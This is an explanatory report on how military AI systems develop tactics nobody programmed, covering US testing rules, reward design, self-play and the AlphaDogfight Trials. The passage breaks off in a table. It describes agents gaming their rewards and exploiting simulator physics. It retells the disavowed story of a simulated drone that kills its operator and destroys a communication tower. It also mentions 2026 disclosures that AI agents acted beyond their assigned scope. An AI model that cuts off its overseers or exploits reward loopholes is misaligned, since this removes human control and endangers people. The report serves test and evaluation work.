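# Emergent tactics in military AI systems: how they arise and how to test them before use

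## Military tactics, emergent behaviour and the test rules that apply

An emergent tactic in a military AI system is a repeatable way of pursuing the mission goal that the system found and nobody had programmed or written down. Such tactics appear when developers give a system a goal and let it find the means through training, usually in simulation. Some improve on what crews already do. Others work only because the simulator differs from the real world, or cross a limit that nobody thought to state. Armed forces need to tell these apart before they let a system use a new tactic, but they developed their testing practices for machines whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance.

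The offset pass is an invented example of an emergent tactic, and the figures given for it here are also invented. An uncrewed aircraft trains in simulated air combat and settles on a manoeuvre that its designers never described. It flies head-on towards its opponent, but far enough to one side to keep a minimum distance as the two pass. In simulation, the offset pass succeeds in 70% of engagements, while the baseline tactic, the currently approved way of doing the same task, succeeds in 60%. Testers have to find out whether this ten-point advantage would hold outside the simulator.

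### Tactics, techniques and procedures

Soldiers usually group tactics, techniques and procedures together as TTPs. Tactics are how a force arranges and uses its units against an opponent. For example, one squad fires on an enemy position to keep the defenders' heads down while a second moves round the flank. Techniques are ways of doing a task within such a plan. The second squad might cross open ground by crawling, using smoke, or making short rushes in which a few soldiers run while the rest cover them. Procedures are fixed steps. A soldier who radios for a medical evacuation gives the location, the radio frequency, the number of casualties by urgency and other details in a set order, so the listener knows what comes next.

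The offset pass is a tactic, though the exact turn that brings the aircraft to its offset position is closer to a technique. A learning system can change either. Departing from a procedure is more serious, because other people rely on the steps staying the same.

### Two kinds of system and two kinds of test

The aircraft in the example is both AI-enabled and autonomous, but the two terms mean different things. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of such systems, defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. An autonomous system has the authority to make decisions without human intervention. A program that suggests routes to a human planner is AI-enabled but not autonomous, while a ground vehicle that finds its own way by following hand-written rules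 is autonomous without using machine learning. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of performing that task.

This affects what testers measure. For an AI component they mostly want measures of performance, such as how often a classifier names the right vehicle, while for an autonomous system they want measures of effectiveness, which show what the whole machine achieves in a mission. An emergent tactic shows up in mission results, but the aircraft's recognition software could score the same before and after the aircraft began flying the offset pass.

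Engineers carry out developmental testing while they are still building the system, to find faults and check it against its specification. In operational testing, representative users operate the system in representative conditions and against representative threats, to judge whether it works in its mission. A developmental test of the aircraft might check that it holds its minimum distance at a range of closing speeds. In an operational test, an ordinary squadron would fly it against people playing a competent enemy. In older programmes, operational testing began after developmental testing ended. The Department of Defense guidebook favours a continuum, in which the two overlap and testing continues after the system enters service.

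### When the unexpected is correct

The Department of Defense manual defines emergent behaviour as "unexpected patterns, actions, or behaviors" that nobody explicitly programmed and that arise when the simple parts of a complex AI system interact. This definition is broad enough to include an aircraft that wobbles once because two of its sensors disagree, and two drones that circle each other indefinitely because each keeps giving way.

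An emergent tactic is emergent behaviour that is repeatable and serves the mission goal, or at least the score that stood in for the goal during training. Repeatable means that the system does it again in similar circumstances, so an observer can describe it and a tester can run it repeatedly. The wobble meets neither condition, and the circling drones meet only the first because their circling achieves nothing.

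Test teams ordinarily treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, and with good reason. They compare what the system does with its specification and report any difference as a defect. The manual takes a similar approach. One of its recommended methods, differential testing, compares the outputs of similar implementations and treats any inconsistency as a sign of faulty behaviour. Operational testers must also measure how often the system performed unintended tasks. Either check could flag the offset pass, since an earlier version of the software flew the baseline tactic and the new version does something else.

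But a surprising behaviour can be correct. Suppose a behaviour is correct if it serves the mission goal, stays within the limits people care about, and would still do both outside the simulator. Whether anyone expected it is a separate question, so there are four combinations of correct or incorrect and expected or unexpected.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The aircraft flies the baseline tactic as its crews know it, and the tactic works. | The aircraft loses its opponent in heavy cloud, a weakness that its designers had predicted. |
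| **Unexpected** | The aircraft flies the offset pass, and the advantage holds against real opponents. | The aircraft flies the offset pass, and the advantage exists only because the simulated opponent cannot turn as hard as a real one. |

Conventional testing works well for expected behaviour, right or wrong, because someone has already written a test case for it. The offset pass is harder to assess because it looks the same in simulation, with the same invented 70% success rate, whether its advantage is real or a simulator artefact. A simulator artefact is an apparent advantage that exists only because the simulation differs from the real world. A team will lose tactics that beat the approved one if it rejects every surprise, but will eventually send an aircraft into combat with a tactic that works only in simulation if it accepts every surprise with a good score.

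Under the manual, operational testers also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can recognise and react to behaviour they did not expect. A winning offset pass may therefore count against the aircraft at first, because the crew working alongside it cannot tell what it is about to do.

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense manual took effect on 9 December 2024. Paragraph 3.2.b requires testing of the complete system to include negative test results and "characterization of emergent behavior" as the system learns and changes. Paragraph 3.7.b requires the working group that plans the tests to document unexpected or emergent behaviour. For the offset pass, this would mean recording what the aircraft does and in what circumstances. The manual gives no criterion for deciding whether such behaviour is a fault or an improvement,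 so a test team could comply fully with both paragraphs and still be unable to tell.

The rules on test data are more helpful. Developers and testers share one test dataset, so that both judge the model on the same data. Testers also keep an independent dataset, which developers never see and which shares no instances with the data used for training, validation or shared tests. It must represent real operations, contain conditions that are new to the model, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. For a tactic, the equivalent would naturally be a reserved set of scenarios with starting positions, weather and opponents that the aircraft never met in training. If the offset pass works only in scenarios that its developers supplied, tests on the reserved scenarios should reveal this.

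Under paragraph 4.1.a, the test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. The program manager sets the criteria that trigger a retest after fielding. Testers must also support safeguards on systems already in service, such as automatic alerts and a way to revert to an earlier version when performance becomes a problem.

The manual's test rules would suit emergent tactics fairly well, but paragraph 1.1.b excludes the systems most likely to produce them. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that people have labelled, such as the type of vehicle in a photograph. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, in which an agent learns which actions earn more reward), generative AI (which produces new text, images or plans) and "other advanced types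 of AI". A supervised classifier can make strange mistakes, but an agent rewarded for winning is much more likely to invent a manoeuvre.

The stated reason is that test procedures for these methods were not yet mature, and in the same paragraph the department promises to update the manual when they are. In July 2026 *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War (a name the Department of Defense now also uses), still gave December 2024 as the date of Manual 5000.101 and showed no change to it. The department had meanwhile issued a new manual in the same series, on developmental testing for cyber security, in February 2026. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by auditors at the US Government Accountability Office, had also told the department to modernise its rules, and its subtitle includes the phrase "needs to update policies".

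Despite the exclusion, developmental and operational testing remain compulsory under the department's general instruction on test and evaluation, and a separate directive covers weapons. A team testing a reinforcement-learning system has no specific procedure to follow, so it has to devise one or adapt the manual's. Adapting the reserved scenarios and the monitoring plan is reasonable, but the standard metrics of accuracy, precision and recall are less suitable because they assume each input has a known right answer, and there is none for how to approach an opponent.

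### Directive 3000.09 and the 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, then-Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the original in November 2012, and it was last updated in January 2023. The directive applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets on their own once an operator has activated them, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

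The Department of Defense guidebook reprints the directive's testing rules. A weapon's hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and validation (checks that they meet their specifications and suit their purpose), followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. That testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". If a system contains AI, testers must also show that the AI is robust according to its design requirements and that its makers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. None of these rules exempts reinforcement learning, so an armed version of the aircraft in the example would fall under the directive even though the manual's procedures leave it out.

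After the first round of operational testing, testers must check that each change to the system has not degraded critical safety features, and look for new operating states. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new or revised state. Changes to the state transition matrix, which lists the states that can follow each operating state, may require new operational testing of the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that require more tests.

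These rules fit a machine with a list of modes, such as search, track and return, better than they fit a learned tactic. An aircraft could begin to fly the offset pass while its software still records plain "engage" mode, with no new state and no change to the matrix. It is unclear from the wording of the testing rules whether the new tactic counts as a new operating state, but a cautious test director would treat it as one.

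Unless an exception applies, senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The reviewers may never see a tactic that emerges late in training or after fielding.

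The directive may not keep its 2023 form for long. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023, so anyone relying on that version may need to check whether a newer one has replaced it. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned of the risks of a rapid update and asked what protections would accompany any revision that compresses testing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing framework because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The senator's concern matters more for emergent tactics,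 because it takes time to work out why an unexpected manoeuvre succeeds, and a compressed schedule is likely to cut that work first.

The September 2025 guidebook is advice and, in its own words, "not a directive". The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for independent government teams doing developmental tests. It covers only autonomous systems that act physically in the world, so software that only advises a commander is outside its scope. It includes machine learning and does not exclude learning by trial and error, so it gives testers of a system like the invented aircraft some of the guidance that the manual lacks. One of its methods is live, virtual and constructive testing, which combines real systems, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. Another is runtime assurance, in which a separate, simpler monitor overrides the learned behaviour when a safety limit is about to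 be breached. The guidebook also recommends applying the principles of Directive 3000.09 to autonomous systems that carry no weapons.

The guidebook acknowledges that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, which makes it hard to say what counts as a departure from them. It also notes that components whose workings nobody can inspect may perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. A companion volume on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), adds that rapid changes of configuration make it harder to generalise from any particular test. A success rate for the offset pass applies only to the version of the software tested, because the next version may fly the pass differently or not at all.

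### British and allied rules

The nearest British equivalent to the American manual is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive for AI across British defence that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Under it, defence organisations name a senior officer who is accountable for the responsible use of AI. The American manual starts with test procedure and stops where that procedure is immature, whereas JSP 936 starts with accountability, which someone can hold even for a system that nobody yet knows how to test properly. JSP 936 therefore establishes who is accountable for an offset pass, but not how they would find out whether the pass works.

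Britain and the United States have also endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, 58 nations had endorsed it by 2025. Russia, China and India had not. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. For systems that keep learning, it also calls for checks, such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. It sets political expectations but does not specify a test procedure. Its commitment to "explicit, well-defined uses" is hard to apply to emergent tactics, because a system that finds its own methods may act outside the use for which it was tested.

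### Who is left to do the testing

Much of this depends on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. It wrote Manual 5000.101, approves exceptions to it for the programmes it oversees, and decides under Directive 3000.09 when a weapon needs more testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. These figures don't show how many of the staff can analyse a learned policy, the skill that updating paragraph 1.1.b would require.

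Some of this testing may move to other offices. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for a new autonomous warfare command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names the Pentagon's portfolio manager for unmanned systems as the office to watch for development testing, and a joint task force on autonomous warfare for operational testing. A Senate bill would go further and give a new robotics command its own operational test authority. Testers inside such a command would probably know the systems better than a small central office could, but they would also work for the organisation that wants the systems in service.

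For a report published on 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different AI weapon or tool among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. The Responsible AI Division, a separate group that helps to teach the department's guidelines, had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring, a tactic that first appears in service would go unrecorded.

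## How AI systems arrive at tactics nobody wrote

The developers of the hypothetical aircraft wrote a simulator, a rule for scoring each engagement and a procedure for adjusting the software after each one. The software developed the offset pass over a very large number of attempts. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, has produced most of the documented examples of emergent tactics. New tactics also appear when several learning agents adapt to one another and when a language model plans its own steps.

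### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step the agent, here the software flying the aircraft, receives an observation, such as its own speed and its opponent's position. It then uses its policy, a learned rule that maps observations to actions, to choose an action such as rolling left or adding thrust. The simulator calculates where both aircraft go next and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent did and stands in for the mission goal. The loop repeats until one side wins, time runs out or an aircraft hits the ground.

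Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained small racing drones this way in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. Each drone's policy takes in 42 numbers, which cover its own velocity and orientation, the corners of the current and next gates, and the opponent's position and velocity. It outputs a thrust and three rates of rotation, 50 times a second in simulation. None of these outputs means "overtake" or "block", so a drone that overtakes does so through a long series of small changes in thrust and rotation.

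Training does not simply go after the largest reward on the next step. It maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards over the whole engagement:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed from t = 0 to t = T

Here rₜ is the reward at time step t, T is the last step, and E means the average over all the ways the engagement might go, given how both sides behave. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, a win worth +1 counts as 0.82 after 20 seconds and 0.55 after a minute. The agent is therefore rewarded more for winning quickly, even if the developer never specified speed as a goal.

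An untrained policy acts roughly at random. In many systems a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much discounted reward usually follows from a given situation. After a batch of engagements, the training procedure compares what followed each action with the critic's estimate. It then adjusts the policy to make actions that turned out better than estimated slightly more probable and the rest slightly less probable, and repeats the process with another batch.

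Small accidents can grow into a tactic this way. Suppose the invented aircraft once drifts wide while closing head-on and happens to win. Training then makes drifting wide a little more likely, so the aircraft does it more often, and the variations that win most often become more likely still. After millions of engagements, the aircraft flies the offset pass every time, but training has produced only a large set of adjusted numbers, with no explanation of why it flies that way.

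### What a collision costs

In a cruder version of the same manoeuvre, the aircraft flies straight at its opponent and keeps no minimum distance. In simulation, this head-on pass wins 70% of engagements, loses 20% and ends in a collision in the remaining 10%. The baseline tactic wins 60%, loses 30% and draws 10%. These figures are invented. The developers award +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. Nobody thought about collisions, so a collision scores 0.

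The head-on pass then scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 on average, and the baseline scores 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Training will favour the pass, although it destroys the aircraft in a collision one time in ten. The software has not malfunctioned, because the pass is the better tactic under the rule the developers wrote.

If a collision deducts c points, the pass scores 0.50 − 0.10c. That equals the baseline's 0.30 when c is 2 and is lower than the baseline when c is above 2.

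| | Win | Loss | Collision | Draw | Score if a collision costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 2 | Costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head-on pass** | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| **Baseline tactic** | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The simulator can't supply the right value of c, the penalty for a collision. A developer might reasonably treat a collision as a loss, since the aircraft is gone either way, but the column for c = 1 shows that the head-on pass would still score higher. To reverse the order, the developer has to count a collision as more than twice as bad as being shot down, which requires a reason from outside the duel, such as debris falling on friendly troops. An air force with cheap drones might instead set c lower, because a collision also destroys the enemy aircraft.

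With a collision penalty of 5, training favours any variation that still wins but avoids collisions. Passing to one side is an obvious candidate, so a heavy enough penalty could move the system from the head-on pass to the offset pass without anyone proposing it.

### Self-play in the Coliseum

An agent that trains against one fixed opponent often learns little beyond how to beat that opponent. In self-play, developers train an agent against current and earlier copies of itself, so the opposition improves as the agent does. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-play system called the Coliseum, which grew out of a project that began in 2018 at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL).

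The Coliseum keeps a store of past agents. The newest agent fights them, and the system periodically calculates its win rate. Once the win rate reaches a target, the Coliseum adds a frozen copy of the agent to the store and continues training under a new version number. A tactic that beat version 3 now has to beat version 4 as well, which learned by fighting agents that used that tactic.

The system draws opponents from the store at random, weighted by skill so that strong agents come up often and weak ones only occasionally. This mix keeps the new agent from learning the quirks of a single rival.

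The Coliseum measures skill with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The system treats the result of each game as a noisy sample of an agent's skill, so a reliable rating takes many games. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%. Because each agent has only one rating, Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A tactic with a high rating inside the store may still fail against an opponent unlike anything in it.

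In a drone experiment, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained a pursuer to keep an evader in its field of view, at first by setting only the newest pursuer against the newest evader. Early in training, each side kept finding ways to counter the other. Later the pursuer had the evader in view more than 90% of the time in every run, and the evader stopped finding defences. Training against stored earlier versions of the opponent prevented this.

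A further version, which picked some opponents more often than others during training, produced agents that were stronger against learned rivals but slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones. Tang and colleagues say in one passage that the selection favours opponents the agent already beats, and in another that it favours opponents the agent loses to, so it is unclear which rule produced this result. The weakness against simple opponents is still worrying for a military user, because a real enemy may fly crudely.

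Self-play still needs a reward the agent can learn from. APL's dogfight simulator gives its true score only at the end of the game, and an untrained agent may lose so often that it learns nothing from the score. Developers can use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way, for instance for getting behind the opponent. They can also use a curriculum, which starts the agent on an easier task and moves it in stages towards the real one. The Coliseum moves the agent up one stage each time the agent reaches its target share of wins.

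APL chose the curriculum, and DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". It also limits what the agent can find, because the developer has already specified part of the solution.

The drone races support the second half of that warning. The usual racing reward gives a drone credit for every bit of distance it closes on the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues trained single drones on it, and these completed 100% of simulated runs on one open track and 98% on another. When the researchers added obstacles that forced the drones to move away from a gate before they could reach it, completion fell to zero on both tracks, because the reward penalized that detour. A sparser reward, given mainly for passing gates and completing laps, left more room for discovery. Drones trained alone on it finished 98% of runs on the easier obstacle track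 but none on the harder one.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best-known case of a learned combat tactic comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from September 2019 to August 2020. The trials were a low-cost preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a larger DARPA programme to build pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. Eight teams took part: Aurora, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and supplied practice opponents.

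Those opponents ranged from an aircraft that flew straight and level to one that APL had trained by self-play. A scripted agent, between the two, recognised the state of the fight and chose a response from a list. For example, if an enemy closed in from behind, such an agent could slow down sharply to make the enemy overshoot. That might surprise a human rival, but it isn't an emergent tactic, because a programmer wrote it.

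At the first trial, in November 2019, the learned agents struggled just to fly. By January 2020 the programme's manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, reported that pilots saw something like basic fighter manoeuvres in their flying. The teams fought one another in May, and DARPA broadcast the finals on 18–20 August. In the semi-finals Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. On the last afternoon Heron's agent, Falco, won all five engagements against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

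Falco won with a close head-on gun attack. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Falco made 213 kills against the other AI agents and was destroyed 16 times. The behaviour was repeatable and served the competition's goal.

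Pilots already knew that a head-on gun attack was possible. Falco routinely opened with one and was accurate enough to make it work. Some of that accuracy came from human design choices. In Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the finals, Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited a control strategy that emphasised smoothness. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs fifty times. When two aircraft came nose to nose, Falco stayed on target during the fractions of a second in which a rival's aim slipped.

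Heron had also trained Falco for a total of about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards and network designs. The developers corrected faults as they went. In earlier trials their agents had flown into the simulated ground in almost half of all defensive situations, so Heron made fixing this its priority for the finals.

In a real training exercise, Falco's winning tactic would have broken the rules. US pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take a gun shot from an angle of more than 135 degrees. The simulation enforced neither limit, and Javorsek said both aircraft were "violating routinely". Aviation Week points out that the limits would not apply in real combat. Banger replied that years of following them had built habits that Falco could exploit.

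The 500-foot rule also protects aircraft from debris. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly through the debris and lose an engine. This danger remains in wartime, when the need to prevent training accidents lapses, so a team that dismissed the rule as a peacetime formality would lose a useful limit.

The simulation also made the tactic easier than it would be in the air. Falco had perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, whereas a real aircraft would rely on imperfect sensors. The gun was a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long that did damage whenever the target was inside it, so Falco never had to learn when to pull a trigger. Falco could lose only points in a collision. The simulation helped Banger too, because he sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the acceleration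 of a real dogfight. The checks on simulator artefacts address how far such simplifications can create a false advantage.

Banger had also watched Falco's earlier fights and could change his approach between engagements, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event. In the fifth fight he manoeuvred hard out of Falco's path and took the combat down to the minimum altitude, where the older agents had often crashed. He lasted longer than he had before but still lost.

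Falco's record of 213 kills and 16 losses against other AI agents is solid evidence of how well it fought those agents in that simulator. Its 5–0 score against Banger is weaker evidence, because an agent with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still win five in a row about one time in twenty, and one pilot doesn't represent all pilots. Before the finals, DARPA's acting deputy director, David Honey, said that the agency's tools were ready for weapon designers to use. DeMay and colleagues were more cautious, listing perfect information among the winning agents' "unrealistic characteristics" and writing that technical and cultural challenges remained. Their caution seems the better guide, although DARPA's follow-on programme later put learned agents in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A.

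### Agents that learn from one another

When several agents learn at once, each new tactic changes the problem for the others. The classic demonstration is the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which was run mainly at OpenAI. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved about a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. The seekers could not move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders received +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents lost points for straying too far from the arena, but they received no reward for touching objects.

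In the early games of hide-and-seek, the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together into forts and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the forts. Ten million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them in place before the seekers could move.

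Quanta Magazine reported that Baker and colleagues had expected the agents in their hide-and-seek simulation to learn hiding, chasing and fort-building, but no tactics beyond those. By 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then riding the box across the arena and over the wall of the fort. They could do this because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground, and if it was gripping the box beneath it, the box moved with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

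Testing these agents after 200 million games would have revealed four strategies and missed two. In runs that used smaller batches of experience, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps away, and when the researchers varied the arena less, fewer strategies appeared. If a tactic doesn't appear in one training run, that is weak evidence that it won't appear in a longer or more varied one.

The reward was the same for locking away an enemy's ramps, which would make sense in a real yard, and for riding a box by pushing on oneself, which would not. OpenAI's post on the study, *Emergent tool use*, adds that agents "quite often" exploit an environment or its physics in ways that the builders never intended.

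Six years later, competition between learning agents produced tactics on real machines. In the main experiment by Pasumarti and colleagues, two drones trained against each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It lost 2 points for a crash that ended its race. No points were assigned specifically for overtaking or blocking, but the drones did both.

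The drones also flew differently depending on their opponent. One reached 9.9 metres per second against an opponent that was still flying, but kept to 8.7 once the opponent had crashed and the points for leading were safe. In one real race, the leading drone swung wide as it entered a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward had no term for this move, which race stewards might call a foul. A crash lost a drone 2 points while winning a lap gained it 50, so a risky move could easily be worthwhile, even counting the later points that a crashed drone gives up.

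In simulation, the competitively trained drones won an average of 91.17% of their races against rivals that the researchers had trained in other ways, with 50 races for each pairing on each track. The real flights were a smaller test, with three races per pairing between 32-gram drones in an indoor hall, where cameras reported their positions. Against one unfamiliar rival, which flew erratically, all three races ended in draws. The competitively trained drone crashed twice when it had a clear lead and once at the start. Pasumarti and colleagues concluded that it is hard to predict how such a policy will perform against a new opponent, and any military user would face this problem.

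Tang and colleagues' pursuit drones developed tactics that nobody had written. In simulation, against a scripted pursuer that always turned directly towards its target, the evader dashed round behind it, slowed until the pursuer began to turn, and then circled just fast enough to stay out of view. In one flight with real drones, the evader dashed to the side of the arena and doubled back behind the pursuer. In another, it swerved rapidly from left to right until the pursuer lost it. The photographs of these flights are good evidence that real drones can fly the manoeuvres, but Tang and colleagues do not report how often the tactics worked. Their abstract also mentions cooperative flanking, although every experiment was one against one.

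Work closer to air warfare has mostly stayed in simulation. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) covers groups of aircraft that fight with missiles beyond visual range. Its training method gives the agents stronger opponents as they improve. In one simulated battle against a rule-based enemy, the agents evaded missiles, then moved to attack and fired their own. The method won more often than existing ones, but the paper leaves transfer to real aircraft for future work.

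The same methods have produced strategies in board games that people had not found in centuries of play. Unlike a chess player, though, a commander sees only part of the battlefield and acts at the same time as everyone else. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023), a chapter of advice to the US Air Force, warns that when a system built with these methods exceeds human ability, it can also fail in "non-intuitive and potentially catastrophic ways". Experts who don't understand why a tactic works will have trouble predicting when it will fail.

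### Language models that plan their own steps

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. Someone states a goal in words, and the model writes a plan and chooses a first step, such as searching a map, running a simulation or drafting an order. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the text, which the model reads to choose the next step. Nobody specifies the steps in advance, so the plan may contain a tactic that no person wrote.

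The invented aircraft learned the offset pass gradually in training and now flies it in much the same way each time. A planning agent could devise a method in a single run for one mission, then choose a different one the next day because an officer worded the goal differently. A tester would therefore need to see an ingenious plan recur before calling it an emergent tactic. The tester has the advantage of a plan in words, but those words may not accurately explain why the model chose each step.

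When an agent plans from an instruction, the instruction largely defines its goal, as a reward does in training, and it can leave things out in the same way. Suppose a commander asks a planning agent to keep hostile aircraft away from a convoy while using as little fuel as possible. The request doesn't rule out using a crewed aircraft as bait. A human staff officer would reject that plan without being told, but the agent may need to be told explicitly.

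Faults are also harder to trace. Armed forces will often adapt a large general model to their own use. According to the National Academies chapter, if the adapted model fails, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the original model, the adaptation or the way the two interact. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 doesn't help, because it excludes generative AI, including these agents.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their assigned scope during tests, in some cases against real organisations. These disclosures provide no evidence that a language model can find a better way to fight.

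### A company's claim and a colonel's story

Shield AI's software flew an autonomous F-16 in US Air Force dogfighting drills. According to FlightGlobal's *‘It will improvise’: Shield AI’s dogfighting algorithm developed novel fighter tactics*, the company's founder says the software can improvise and has developed air combat tactics that a human pilot would be unlikely to use.

The claim is plausible, given what Falco did, but it is a company's account of its own product and can't replace test data. An outsider would want a description of the manoeuvre, the tactic it was compared with, the number of engagements and the results. It would also help to know why human pilots don't use the manoeuvre. They may never have thought of it, or they may have rejected it for good reasons.

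The most famous story about a military AI breaking an unstated limit describes events that did not happen. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator gave the final yes or no. When the drone lost points because of the operator's refusals, it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

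After the story spread, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He called it a hypothetical case from outside the military and added, "we've never run that experiment" (The War Zone, *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*). The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners might have run, but it found no evidence that the events took place and could not trace the origin of the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

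Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and the logic is the same as in the collision example. A penalty for killing the operator covers only that act, so training shifts to another act that earns points. But the story requires some unusual conditions. The drone must be allowed to fire when the operator says nothing, because if it needed a yes, killing the operator would stop it from earning points. The simulator must also make the operator and the tower destructible and let the drone fire at them. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible.

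Test directors can use the story as a reason to check whether an agent could gain in any way by cutting off its operator. The story is not evidence of how often that happens.

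## Setting the mission goal, limits and pass criteria

Commanders often give orders as intent, a short statement of what they want to achieve and why, and leave their subordinates to choose the means. A commander might tell a fighter squadron to clear enemy aircraft from a stretch of sky so that transports can cross it. The pilots know without being told that they shouldn't ram enemy aircraft or chase them over a neutral border. A learning system doesn't have this background knowledge, so the invented aircraft came to treat collisions as carrying no penalty.

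In its guidebook, the Department of Defense traces part of this problem to the concept of operations, the document that describes how a force plans to use a system. These documents have traditionally left out many assumptions because human readers can supply them, but designers and testers of an autonomous system need those assumptions in writing.

Before training starts, the commander's staff, the developers and the testers can turn the intent into four written items. The outcome is what the commander wants the mission to achieve. The limits apply whatever the outcome, so no number of wins makes up for a breach. The conditions of use set out where, when and against whom the system may operate, and testers use the measures to decide whether it passes. Here is how the four items might read for the invented aircraft, using invented figures.

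| Item | Entry for the invented aircraft |
|---|---|
| **Outcome** | The aircraft shoots down its opponent and survives. |
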